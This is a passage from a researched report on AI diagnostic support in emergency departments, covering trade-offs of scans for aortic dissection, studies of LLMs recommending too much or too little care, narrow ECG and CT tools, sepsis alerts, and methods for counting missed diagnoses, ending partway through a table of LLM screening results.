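| Dissections per 10,000 patients | Specificity | Dissections found | Negative scans | Negative scans per dissection found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 3 | 500 | 167 |
| 10 | 95% | 3 | 167 | 56 |
| 10 | 70% | 3 | 999 | 333 |
| 100 | 85% | 30 | 495 | 17 |
| 1 | 85% | 0.3 | 500 | 1,667 |

The rate in the last row is close to the rate among all emergency visits, so running the software on every patient would find very few dissections per scan. A hospital could improve that yield by choosing which patients the software assesses.

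At the rates Thokala and colleagues use, 500 negative scans would lead to about 25 further scans for incidental findings and cause about 0.75 cancers through radiation. At 20 minutes each, the 500 scans would occupy a scanner for 167 hours. Diagnosing three dissections promptly instead of missing them would save about 0.7 lives within two months. In QALYs, the benefit (about 5.9 gained) is much larger than the harm from radiation (about 0.09 lost).

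However, doctors would have found most of these dissections without the software. In Sweden, they initially missed 16 of 98 cases of acute aortic syndrome. At that rate, they would have missed an average of only about 0.5 of the three dissections, so each extra dissection found would require roughly 1,000 negative scans. The true number would be somewhat lower, because some of those scans would have been done anyway.

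#### Choosing whom to scan

The example assumes that clinicians pick a third of the named patients more or less at random. They could do better with the risk score and D-dimer test mentioned in the first section. The score gives one point for a predisposing condition, such as a known aortic aneurysm, one for typical pain, and one for an examination finding, such as unequal blood pressures in the arms. Under a rule based on Canadian guidelines, doctors scan everyone with two or three points, plus anyone with one point and a raised D-dimer. According to Thokala and colleagues, this rule detects 93% of cases and clears 67% of patients without the condition.

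Among the 1,509 patients for whom the hypothetical system suggests dissection, the rule would find about 8 of the 9 cases, with about 494 negative scans. That is nearly three times as many cases for the same number of scans. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the software and the score rely on some of the same findings. Many of the patients for whom the software suggests dissection would have sudden, tearing pain, which adds a point to the score whether or not they have a dissection.

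Even with a good rule, a hospital may not have enough scanners. Thokala and colleagues estimate that a typical hospital sees 3,281 patients a year whose symptoms could indicate acute aortic syndrome, and that it scans 298 of them. Applying the rule to all 3,281 would require 1,085 scans. If doctors first excluded patients they thought had no chance of the condition, applying the rule to the rest would require 465.

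A suggestion list could undo some of that saving. Once dissection is on the list, a doctor may no longer be willing to rule it out without a scan, and the number of scans could move from 465 toward 1,085. The extra scans would be useful only if doctors are now ruling out patients who do have a dissection, and Thokala and colleagues say that nobody knows how accurate these exclusions are.

### Do LLMs recommend too much?

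In an early study, LLMs were far too cautious about emergency patients. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the history and examination notes from visits to a San Francisco emergency department. The models had to decide whether each patient needed admission, imaging or antibiotics, and their answers were compared with what the hospital had done. Each of the three questions was tested on 10,000 visits, half of them with patients who had received the care in question.

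With a plain prompt, GPT-4 recommended admission for all but 14 of the 5,000 patients whom the hospital had admitted, but also for 3,778 of the 5,000 whom it had not. Telling the model to recommend admission only if absolutely required cut the unnecessary admissions to 2,982 but raised the number of admitted patients it would have sent home to 92. For imaging, the same instruction cut unnecessary recommendations from 2,707 to 1,867 but raised omissions from 492 to 994.

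In a further sample of 1,000 visits with a realistic mix of patients, GPT-4's advice on admission matched the hospital's decision 43 to 58% of the time, depending on the wording of the request, compared with 83% for a resident doctor's advice. But GPT-4 recommended antibiotics too rarely. When asked plainly, it missed 37% of the patients who had received them. The study also treated the hospital's decisions as correct, so it counted a model as wrong for disagreeing with a doctor who had overtreated someone. These models are now several generations old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

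GPT-4o, a later model, showed a similar tendency in a Turkish study, *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* (Yıldırım, Aykut and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked it whether 221 patients with serious breathing problems should go home, to a ward or to intensive care. The hospital had admitted 173 of them and sent 48 home. Given basic data and blood gas results, GPT-4o correctly identified 76.9% of the admitted patients and 56.2% of those sent home. With further blood tests and CT findings added, it identified 91.9% of the admitted patients but only 20.8% of those sent home, meaning it would have admitted 38 of the 48.

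Eleven of those 38 returned to the emergency department within 14 days, so GPT-4o may have been right about some of them. But people with chronic lung disease often return, and a return visit doesn't prove that the patient should have stayed. All of these patients were ill enough to need a chest scan and a lung specialist, so the study is weak evidence about typical emergency patients.

#### Care plans at three times the price

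Newer systems also recommend more care than doctors do. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study in the journal NEJM AI in which 24 AI systems wrote care plans for 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. The researchers priced every test and referral at 2026 Medicare rates. The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, 3.2 times the $97 for the physicians' plans. Systems built for medicine recommended no less care than general-purpose ones.

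Tests accounted for $176 of the cost of the AI care plans and $71 of the cost of the physicians' plans, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). Much of the difference came from the two-thirds of visits in which the physician ordered no tests. The AI systems recommended tests in 45 to 79% of those visits. Telling the systems to be cost-conscious narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

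The most common additions were routine blood tests, such as cholesterol, thyroid function and a measure of long-term blood sugar. None of these will reveal a torn aorta or a blood clot in the lungs, so a large share of the extra spending would not help physicians catch dangerous conditions. But nearly a fifth of the AI plans included something useful that clinical guidelines recommend and the physician had left out.

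Doctors can ignore the advice, so these extra tests and false alarms may not happen in practice. CT use in the Swiss trial was about the same with and without Isabel Pro. For the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that spending on most types of medication was similar in both groups, and that antibiotic costs were 15 US cents per patient lower with the tool. Neither trial found a clear benefit for patients. If doctors mostly disregard a list, it leads to few extra tests and prevents few missed diagnoses. A redesign that makes them follow it more often would probably increase the benefits, but also the tests and false alarms.

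LLMs can also recommend too little care. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a test of ChatGPT Health, a product for the public. In over half of the written emergency cases, ChatGPT Health advised people to seek care within 24 to 48 hours when they needed it immediately. More testing doesn't guarantee safety. Most of the agents in EDBench-CP spent over $300 on the median patient and still missed about a quarter or more of the dangerous conditions.

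### Telling a model how bad a miss is

Telling an LLM how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm should change the probability of disease above which it calls a patient high-risk. Under the threshold formula, that cutoff should be 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and 95.2% if a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss.

In the diabetes experiment described earlier, Liu and colleagues tried ratios from 20:1 to 1:20 on a larger and a smaller version of two open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Of the 12 combinations of model and wording, only the two larger models with the original wording worked consistently. In most of the failures, a larger number pushed the answers in the same direction whether it referred to misses or false alarms. With one paraphrase, the larger Qwen model became less likely to answer "high risk" as the stated weight of a miss increased,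 which is the opposite of what a hospital would want.

The models seem to have processed the relevant information without using it properly. Liu and colleagues could recover from the models' internal activity both the patient's risk and which error the instruction had described as worse. The risk estimates were about as accurate as those from conventional statistical methods.

Without instructions on how to weigh misses against false alarms, all four models tended to answer "high risk". They gave that answer for 88 to 98% of the women with diabetes and 51 to 72% of those without it. If a hospital gives no such instructions, the balance between misses and false alarms therefore depends on which model it uses.

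The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the test only covered ratios up to 20:1. A testing threshold of 0.4% for dissection implies that missing a case is about 240 times as bad as an unnecessary scan.

A safer design would have the model estimate a probability and separate software apply the cutoff, as in Decision2Care. The hospital could then see and change the cutoff directly. But the probabilities would have to be accurate for risks well below 1%, and checking them would take many thousands of patients, because only about four in 1,000 patients with a true risk of 0.4% would have a dissection.

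### The case for over-testing

Doctors have a good reason to scan generously. A missed dissection can kill someone who would otherwise have lived for decades, while a negative scan usually takes an hour or two and adds a tiny risk of cancer. At the 0.4% threshold, about 240 patients need a scan for every dissection found, so a doctor can get hundreds of negative results in a row without making a mistake. A hospital shouldn't judge a suggestion list solely by how many of the scans it prompts are negative.

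The argument is weaker when a test can't detect anything urgent, as with most of the routine blood tests in the AI care plans. It also depends on what treatment can achieve. Thokala and colleagues left out patients too frail for surgery, who have less to gain from a diagnosis. Their estimates of the harm from delay come from limited observational data. In the Dutch study, 30-day mortality was similar whether or not the first differential included dissection. If finding a case gained half as many QALYs as Thokala and colleagues assume, the threshold at £30,000 per QALY would nearly triple, to about 1.2%.

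The answer also depends on a person's values. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a weight to the formula for treatment decisions to represent how much a person minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. Doubling that weight doubles the threshold, so two patients with the same symptoms could reasonably make different choices.

These figures justify some over-testing for dissection, provided doctors use a score or blood test to decide who gets a scan. Scanning every patient whose list includes dissection would be hard to defend in a department with a queue for the scanner.

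### The missing data

The most useful missing number is how often a system lists each dangerous condition for patients who don't have it. Measuring this would require a large group of ordinary emergency patients, including those who went home. The Swiss researchers could calculate it from the Isabel Pro lists they recorded, at least for the complaints they studied.

Researchers would also need to record which tests doctors ordered because of the list, how many of the cases found would otherwise have been missed, and how much longer other patients waited. They would need to follow up incidental findings too, because some lead to useful treatment and others only to more tests. Thokala and colleagues found no credible estimates of the overall benefit or harm of incidental findings. For acute aortic syndrome alone, they calculate that removing all the uncertainty in their model would be worth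 up to £17.75 million to the British health service over five years.

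## Do tools aimed at one condition work better than general lists?

Tools that look for one condition in one kind of data have stronger evidence than general lists of suggested diagnoses. In a randomised trial in Taiwan, software that reads electrocardiograms got heart attack patients treated sooner. In other studies, AI helped doctors catch more brain haemorrhages and pulmonary embolisms on CT scans. But these tools mostly correct misread tests, and they do much less for a patient whose doctor never suspected the condition and so never ordered the test.

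### Why one question is easier than many

A suggestion list gives possible diagnoses for a patient, while a narrow tool gives a yes-or-no answer to one question, such as whether an electrocardiogram shows a blocked coronary artery.

An electrocardiogram machine records the same 12 traces from everyone, whereas Isabel Pro's input depended on which symptoms the doctor typed. Researchers can also check a positive result fairly reliably with an angiogram, an X-ray that uses injected dye to show whether a coronary artery is blocked. In DDX-BRO, the Swiss trial of Isabel Pro, two doctors agreed only moderately on whether a patient's diagnosis had changed. A positive electrocardiogram result also has an obvious next step, which is to call the team that reopens arteries, while a doctor who sees "spinal abscess" fourth on a list has no equally obvious next step.

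Software with a fixed input can run automatically, which makes large trials much easier. The Taiwanese trial covered 43,234 patients. DDX-BRO needed nurses to enrol each patient and remind the doctors, and its analysis included 1,204 patients.

### Electrocardiograms

When a coronary artery is blocked, a part of the electrocardiogram trace, the ST segment, often rises. If it rises far enough in neighbouring traces, doctors diagnose an ST-elevation heart attack and try to open the artery with a balloon as quickly as possible. In the Taiwanese trial, AI read the electrocardiograms and alerted doctors to this type of heart attack. Among emergency patients, the median time from arrival to balloon was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 minutes without them, according to the review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*.

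Saving fourteen minutes is worthwhile when heart muscle is dying. But the result is about speed, not missed diagnoses, and it comes from the type of heart attack that is easiest to see on an electrocardiogram.

#### Blocked arteries that the standard criteria miss

Some blocked arteries raise the ST segment too little to meet the diagnostic threshold, or not at all. Queen of Hearts, made by the Slovak company Powerful Medical, is meant to find these as well. Its developers trained it on more than 18,000 electrocardiograms, using angiograms to determine which patients had a blockage.

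Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, tested software that looks for a blocked coronary artery. They ran it on old electrocardiograms from 24,511 patients who had come to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. Of these, 467 (1.9%) had a blocked artery. The software flagged 52% of them, while the standard criteria flagged 23%. Specificity was about the same, at 99% for the software and 98% for the standard criteria.

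The standard criteria missed 360 of the blocked arteries. Queen of Hearts detected 143 of those but also raised 188 false alarms, or 1.3 for each extra case. By comparison, finding a dissection in the earlier example took well over a hundred negative scans. Of the 480 patients the software flagged, 376 were having a heart attack, though some of them did not have a completely blocked artery.

A hospital could catch more blocked arteries by lowering the software's cutoff. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.05 would have caught another 57 and caused another 581 false alarms. The software would still have missed 167, over a third of the total, probably because some blockages leave little sign on the first electrocardiogram.

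The main weakness of this study is that it compared the software with a computer applying the standard criteria, not with doctors reading the traces. Doctors can also ask about the pain and repeat the test. They had evidently noticed something in many of the same patients, because among patients with a blocked artery, those the software flagged had an angiogram after a median of 2.8 hours, compared with 19 hours for those it didn't flag. Still, only about 10% of the flagged patients had one within 90 minutes, so an alert could have saved time.

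The reference diagnosis was also less certain than it sounds. The Swedish registry recorded a complete blockage in 252 of the 467 patients. For most of the others, Lindow and colleagues inferred one from high troponin levels or from angiogram reports and films. Three of the authors own shares in Powerful Medical, although the company took no part in deciding who had a blocked artery.

#### Why the reported accuracy varies so much

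The review *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* describes an earlier international evaluation in which AI detected about 81% of blocked arteries, compared with 33% for the standard criteria. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* studied 2,523 American patients whose doctors had already called the catheterisation team. AI flagged 93.8% of those whose heart attack came from an identifiable diseased artery.

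The choice of patients probably explains most of the gap between 52% and 94%. Doctors had sent the American patients for an emergency procedure because their electrocardiograms already looked alarming. In Sweden, ambulance crews took patients with obvious ST elevation straight to the heart unit, which left the emergency departments with the harder cases. The Swedish figure therefore better indicates how the software would perform on patients an emergency doctor might miss.

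The American study design is more useful for judging false alarms. In a registry of 1,032 patients with suspected heart attacks at three hospitals, the AI tool Queen of Hearts cut needless calls to the catheterisation team from 41.8% to 7.9% and raised sensitivity from 71% to 92%, according to UTHealth Houston (2025).

Other software may raise many more false alarms. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* describes a Korean hospital that showed doctors the AI's reading on alternate days during 2024. For ST-elevation heart attacks, the AI's sensitivity was 96.7%, compared with 68.3% for doctors reading alone. Its specificity was 75.9%, compared with the doctors' 84.5%. Among 100 patients without this kind of heart attack, the AI would raise about 24 false alarms and the doctors about 16.

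#### A narrow tool against general models

*ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Akar, Kokulu and Sert, 2026) compared Queen of Hearts with two general-purpose LLMs and ten emergency doctors. All read the same 36 electrocardiograms, 24 of which came from patients with a blocked artery. Each LLM read every trace five times, and the researchers used its majority answer. They also used the majority answer of the five specialists and that of the five residents.

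| Reader | Blocked arteries missed, of 24 | False alarms, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 1 | 4 |
| Emergency specialists | 8 | 1 |
| Emergency residents | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 11 | 1 |

The narrow tool missed far fewer blockages than the LLMs or the doctors. It also raised more false alarms than ChatGPT or the specialists, although 12 patients are too few to measure that properly. The LLMs often changed their answers when given the same trace again. Gemini's average stated confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong, so a doctor could learn almost nothing from it.

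This is good evidence against asking a general chatbot to read an electrocardiogram, at least with the models of early 2026. It is weak evidence about suggestion lists, because the researchers withheld the patient's age, sex and symptoms, which are most of what an LLM would use to suggest diagnoses, and asked only about the condition Queen of Hearts was built for.

### CT scans

AI software can examine a CT scan as soon as the scanner finishes. It may then move a suspicious scan up the radiologist's list so that it is read sooner, or mark the suspicious spot so that it is harder to overlook. Hospitals often buy one product for both purposes, but the evidence for each is different.

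#### Faster reading

At the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, an AI tool that moved scans with suspected pulmonary embolism up the reading list cut the time to a report by about 13 minutes, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-assisted tool cuts CTPA report turnaround, exam wait times* (2023). At Yale, AI triage improved neither the time to a report nor how long embolism patients stayed, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026). A hospital with a long queue of unread scans has more to gain from reordering it, which may explain the difference.

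Neither result is about missed diagnoses. A radiologist who reads the scans in a different order can still overlook the same clot. Thirteen minutes is also a small part of the delay for most patients whose condition is missed, such as the Swedish patient misdiagnosed with gastritis, whose dissection took 23 hours to find.

#### Fewer misses

*External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* compared three ways of reading chest scans at three centres.

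| Reader | Embolisms missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 17 | 12 |
| AI alone | 7 | 36 |
| Radiologists with AI | 2 | 5 |

The radiologists and the AI seem to have missed mostly different clots, which researchers have yet to show for doctors and suggestion lists. The last column is even more encouraging, because the radiologists rejected nearly all of the AI's false alarms. If they had accepted everything it flagged, they would have ended up with at least 36. They probably rejected so many because a radiologist can look at the marked spot and see, for example, that it is a lymph node. A doctor who reads "pulmonary embolism" on a suggestion list has no equally quick way to check.

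In *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested brain haemorrhage detection by readers who are more likely to need help. Fifteen emergency clinicians, ten general radiologists and five radiographers each read 150 head scans from Oxford, then read them again with the AI's findings at least two weeks later. Their sensitivity for haemorrhage rose from 84.6% to 91.6%. For any critical abnormality, including strokes and skull fractures, it rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, while specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. With AI, the emergency clinicians found about as many of the abnormal scans as the radiologists did without it.

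About two-thirds of the scans in this experiment were abnormal. If only 50 of every 1,000 head scans in an emergency department showed something critical, readers using AI would find 3 or 4 more of the 50 but raise about 52 more false alarms among the other 950, or roughly 15 for each extra critical scan found. The readers always worked without AI first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

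AI may add almost nothing where radiologists read every scan. In a prospective study of AI for brain haemorrhage, radiologists' sensitivity was about 99% both with and without the software, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage*. That study was not randomised, and its software dates from 2021. In one evaluation covered by *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, a false alarm for haemorrhage added 1 minute and 14 seconds to the median reading time. Such software is probably most useful at night or in a small hospital, when an emergency doctor has to act on a scan before a radiologist has seen it.

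### Sepsis alerts

Aiming a tool at one condition does not guarantee that it will work well, as sepsis shows. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. No single test confirms it, and it can look like many other illnesses, so alert systems check the electronic record for a pattern of vital signs, blood results and other data.

Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis alert from the records company Epic before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The alert would have fired in 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

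A sepsis alert called COMPOSER did better at two emergency departments in San Diego. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis who were treated before or after nurses began to receive its warnings. Deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), and more patients received the recommended treatment on time. The study had no randomised control group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the improvement.

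The two studies measured different things, so they can't show how much better COMPOSER is. Epic's alert might have helped some patients despite its poor accuracy, and COMPOSER might do worse in Michigan. But the studies show that a hospital can't assume an alert works just because it targets a single disease and other hospitals use it.

### Warnings that name no disease

Some tools predict how ill a patient will become without suggesting why. At triage, such a prediction could lead staff to see a patient with an unrecognised aortic dissection sooner.

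Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, combined four studies of AI that predicts critical illness in adult emergency patients. If one patient later became critically ill and another didn't, the AI would give the first a higher score about 87% of the time. Ashour and El-Banna estimate that AI-assisted triage could prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits and add 45 to 120 false alarms. These estimates come from a model with assumed cutoffs and have not been observed in any hospital.

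*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial of an AI that estimated patients' risk of death from an electrocardiogram and warned the doctor if it was high. The trial included 15,965 patients in Taiwan, who came from both emergency and inpatient departments, according to Lin, Lin and Liu in *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). That difference would mean one death prevented for about every 140 patients.

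High-risk patients received more intensive care when their doctors got the alert, which is a plausible way for it to save lives. But the confidence interval barely excludes no effect. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the control group, and an alert that doesn't name a disease seems unlikely to prevent over 90% of such deaths. Several researchers also stood to gain financially from the system. Researchers should repeat the trial in another country before anyone relies on it.

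MARS-ED, the Dutch trial, also gave doctors a risk score without a diagnosis, and it hardly changed their plans. ReachMD reports that admissions and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups. With 1,303 patients, the trial was too small to detect a fall in deaths like the one in Taiwan, but it should have been big enough to detect a large change in treatment. The Dutch doctors looked at the score after a full assessment, while the Taiwanese doctors received a warning message about selected patients. The interruption may have mattered more than the quality of the prediction.

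### What narrow tools leave out

CT software can help only after someone has ordered a scan, and a doctor who has not considered a condition has little reason to order one. A hospital can also run the software on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons, though this does not help patients who go home without a scan. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* describes a hospital that did this to look for embolisms on any scan that included part of the chest.

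Electrocardiogram software can help assess more patients because most people with chest pain get the test, but it only checks for heart problems. For the Swedish patient with "gastritis", Queen of Hearts would probably have correctly found no blocked artery, but this would not have helped identify the real problem. A busy doctor might even have taken the result to mean that nothing serious was wrong.

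A positive result could do more harm. Several of the missed Swedish patients had electrocardiogram changes like those of a heart attack. An alert for a blocked artery might well have fired for some of them, giving the doctor another reason to settle on the wrong diagnosis and prescribe blood thinners. With a list that included both heart attack and dissection, the doctor would at least have seen the alternative. Nobody seems to have studied how often electrocardiogram alerts fire in patients with a dissection.

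Some dangerous conditions also have no routine test for software to read. Most patients with back pain, for example, don't get a scan that would reveal a spinal abscess.

A hospital could buy a separate tool for each of the 15 conditions that cause most of the serious harm, but the false alarms would add up. If it ran all 15 tools on every patient, each tool had a specificity of 95%, and their errors were independent, 54% of patients with none of the conditions would set off at least one alarm. With a specificity of 99%, the figure would be 14%. The alarms would also arrive separately, so the doctor would have to work out which was the most urgent.

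### Better tools, or easier ones to study?

Both explanations are partly true. Narrow tools work better for one kind of error, misread tests. A quarter of the British incident reports described earlier involved a wrong response to a scan or test result that staff already had. Suggestion lists can't correct those errors, while Queen of Hearts and the CT software find abnormalities that doctors overlook. Doctors can also check a marked image quickly, which makes them better at rejecting the AI's mistakes.

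For conditions the doctor never considered, the evidence mostly shows that narrow tools are easier to study, not that they work better. Researchers can measure minutes to treatment in every heart attack patient, and a large trial will detect a modest improvement. DDX-BRO had no such direct measure, and in a trial of its size a suggestion list could appear useless even if it prevented as many serious misses as an electrocardiogram alert. No trial has compared the two kinds of tool by randomly assigning emergency patients to one or the other.

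A trial under way in Lugano, Switzerland, should provide a harder test of the narrow approach. It is enrolling 500 patients with a suspected heart attack whose doctors see no clear ST elevation, so a hospital might treat any blocked artery among them too late. For half of the patients, doctors receive the reading from Powerful Medical's software straight away. The researchers will compare deaths from heart disease within 30 days, how quickly patients with a blocked artery reach treatment, and how high their troponin rises, which indicates how much heart muscle died. They expect to finish collecting data in August 2027, according to the trial record on Syfrah (2025). With only 500 patients, the trial is more likely to show faster treatment than fewer deaths.

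## How can a hospital tell whether a system reduces missed conditions?

A hospital usually can't tell from its own miss rate whether a system reduces missed conditions, because serious misses are rare and the hospital never learns about many of them. Reviewing past cases can show which conditions its doctors miss and whether a system would have listed them. To show that a system prevents serious harm, researchers would need a randomised trial with tens or hundreds of thousands of patients.

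### Why misses are hard to count

A department learns of a miss only if something happens to the patient later and somebody connects it with the first visit. Early studies of diagnostic error relied on malpractice claims and cases hospitals had already noticed, according to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, so they mostly covered the more harmful errors.

Patients may also return to a different hospital. Dizziness is sometimes the main symptom of a stroke, and Kerber, Sangha and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative Incidence of Stroke Disability and Mortality Following Emergency Department Discharge*, followed 77,315 people sent home after a visit for dizziness to 13 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in southern California. Within 30 days, 94 of them were admitted to hospital with a stroke. Twenty of the 94 went outside the Kaiser network, including 11 of the 33 who died or could not go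 straight home afterwards. The researchers knew about these 20 because Kaiser also insures them and receives the bills. Most hospitals have no such records and would not have known about a third of the worst outcomes.

A few patients die before they can return. Kerber and colleagues found only four more stroke deaths by searching a national death register, so such deaths seem uncommon for stroke. They may be more common for aortic dissection, and without an autopsy, the death certificate may wrongly list a heart attack as the cause.

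Even with complete records, the count depends on how much time researchers allow between the first visit and the later diagnosis. In their Medicare study, Lin and colleagues estimated a miss rate of 3.2% with a nine-day window, 4.0% with a 14-day window and 5.3% with a 30-day window. A longer window catches slower diseases, but it also includes more patients who did not yet have the condition at the first visit.

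Comparing death rates between missed and promptly diagnosed patients can also mislead. Among patients with bleeding within the brain, 31.5% of those whom an emergency department had recently sent home died within 30 days, compared with 37.5% of the others. Lin and colleagues attribute this difference to doctors being more likely to miss mild cases. A system that helped doctors find more mild cases would likewise lower the death rate among diagnosed patients, even if it prevented no deaths.

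### Reviewing records

The most direct method is to have doctors read the records and judge whether someone could have made the diagnosis sooner. Many researchers use a structured questionnaire called the Revised Safer Dx Instrument. Reviewers first consider statements about the record, such as whether the history pointed to a diagnosis that nobody considered, and then decide whether there was a missed opportunity. If there was, they can complete a second form about what went wrong. This form is useful for judging suggestion lists because it can distinguish cases in which a doctor overlooked a condition from those in which a test result was lost.

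The questionnaire makes reviews more consistent, but reviewers still disagree. In a children's intensive care unit, reviewers using the original version agreed on 93.6% of cases (kappa 0.72), according to AHRQ. Emergency records seem to be harder to judge. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026), two emergency physicians reviewed each of 288 records from nine American hospitals and agreed on 81.9% of them.

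That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because only 39 of the records (13.5%) contained a missed opportunity. Two reviewers who each picked 13.5% of the records at random would agree about 77% of the time. Marks and colleagues also report a score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect, on a measure of agreement designed for lopsided data like these.

Hindsight causes some of the disagreement. A reviewer who knows that a patient had a dissection will notice the word "tearing" in the notes, and may forget how many patients with similar notes had nothing serious. To reduce this problem, a hospital can show reviewers the record only up to discharge, ask what they would have considered, and then reveal the outcome. Reviewers also shouldn't know whether the doctor used the software.

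Reviewing every record would take too long. The physicians in the American study spent a median of five minutes on each one. At that speed, a single reviewer would need about 2,100 hours, which is more than a full-time job, to read a year's records from a department with 25,000 annual visits.

### Return visits and other triggers

To save time, hospitals search their records for events that often follow a miss, and review only those cases. Researchers call these searches electronic triggers. Common ones find patients who went home but returned and were admitted within a few days, and patients who went to an ordinary ward but needed intensive care within 24 hours.

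Most of the records these triggers flag contain no missed opportunity. In the study by Marks and colleagues, reviewers found missed opportunities in 11.0% of the patients who returned within 72 hours and in 18.6% of those who moved to intensive care. *Incorporating Machine Learning Driven Factors in the Design of Electronic-triggers* (2025) found lower rates at another academic department, where 5.2% of returns within 10 days and 8.2% of intensive care transfers involved a diagnostic error. Triggers for a specific danger can be much more precise. In US veterans' hospitals, 47% of the records flagged by a trigger for missed strokes contained a missed opportunity.

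Triggers also don't catch missed conditions in patients who recover or go elsewhere. In the Swiss trial by Hautz and colleagues, only 4% of the reviewed patients without any of the four warning signs had a missed opportunity. But most patients had no warning sign, so at that rate they would account for about a quarter of all missed opportunities. The 4% was two patients, so the true share could be much smaller or larger.

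A hospital shouldn't use the number of return visits as a measure of safety. If a new system prompts doctors to tell more patients to come back if they get worse, returns will rise even though care becomes safer.

### SPADE

Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE) is a statistical method for finding missed diagnoses in large sets of hospital or insurance records. It pairs a symptom that doctors often consider harmless with a dangerous disease that can cause it, and counts how often patients diagnosed with the first are later hospitalized for the second. Newman-Toker, who led the AHRQ review, helped develop the method.

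The best-developed pair is dizziness and stroke. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Dizzy Stroke ED Specs* gives the calculation for a single emergency department. The hospital identifies everyone it sent home with a diagnosis of harmless dizziness over three years, then counts how many were admitted to any hospital with a stroke in the next 30 days. Some of those strokes would have happened anyway, so the hospital estimates the usual number in 30 days by counting the strokes between days 91 and 360 and dividing by nine.

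Suppose that, of 10,000 patients with dizziness, 30 have a stroke in the first 30 days and 90 have one between days 91 and 360. The later period contains nine 30-day periods, so the usual number is 90 ÷ 9 = 10 strokes per 30 days, and the department has 30 − 10 = 20 excess strokes per 10,000 visits. Hospitals using this method attribute the excess to missed diagnoses, because a major stroke often comes within weeks after a minor one. In the data that Johns Hopkins Medicine presents, strokes peak soon after a dizziness visit but heart attacks do not, which supports this explanation.

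Kerber and colleagues are more sceptical about treating later strokes as missed ones. More than half of the 94 strokes in their study were towards the front of the brain, whereas strokes that cause dizziness are mostly at the back. Many of those patients may have had harmless dizziness and then an unrelated stroke. Subtracting the usual rate of stroke should remove such coincidences on average, but someone still has to read the records to find out which patients had a missed stroke.

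#### Too few strokes in one hospital

The dizziness measure also shows how little one department can learn from its own results. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 3614* reports scores for 967 American emergency departments from 2015 to 2017, based on Medicare patients. The average was 17.7 excess strokes per 10,000 visits. Each department had about 400 eligible visits over the three years, so the average department had 0.7 excess strokes. One stroke more or fewer would change its score by about 25 points, more than the average score. At least a quarter of the departments had negative scores.

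The panel that assessed the measure's methods rated the measure as moderately reliable. Its median reliability was 0.59, below the panel's threshold of 0.7, and the measure was not reliable for departments with fewer than 250 eligible visits in three years. Johns Hopkins Medicine says the measure has since been endorsed as a national quality metric.

Pooling many hospitals reduces the noise, but a before-and-after comparison can still mislead. The average score fell by a third, from 26.6 in 2009 to 2011 to 17.7 in 2015 to 2017, although the later figure covers more hospitals. Hospitals that had installed diagnostic software in 2012 could easily have credited it with this improvement. The comparison also needs similar hospitals without the software to show what would have happened anyway.

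### Using LLMs to find missed opportunities

An LLM can read a flagged record in seconds, so it could do much of the first screening. Marks and colleagues tested six models on their 288 records. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer on whether there was a missed opportunity, estimated its probability and explained the answer. The table compares the yes-or-no answers with the physicians' final judgement.

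| Model | Returns within 72 hours: found, of 21 | False alarms, of 170 | Moves to intensive care: found, of 18 | False alarms, of 79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 75 | 10 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 72 | 4 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 52 | 4 | 5 |
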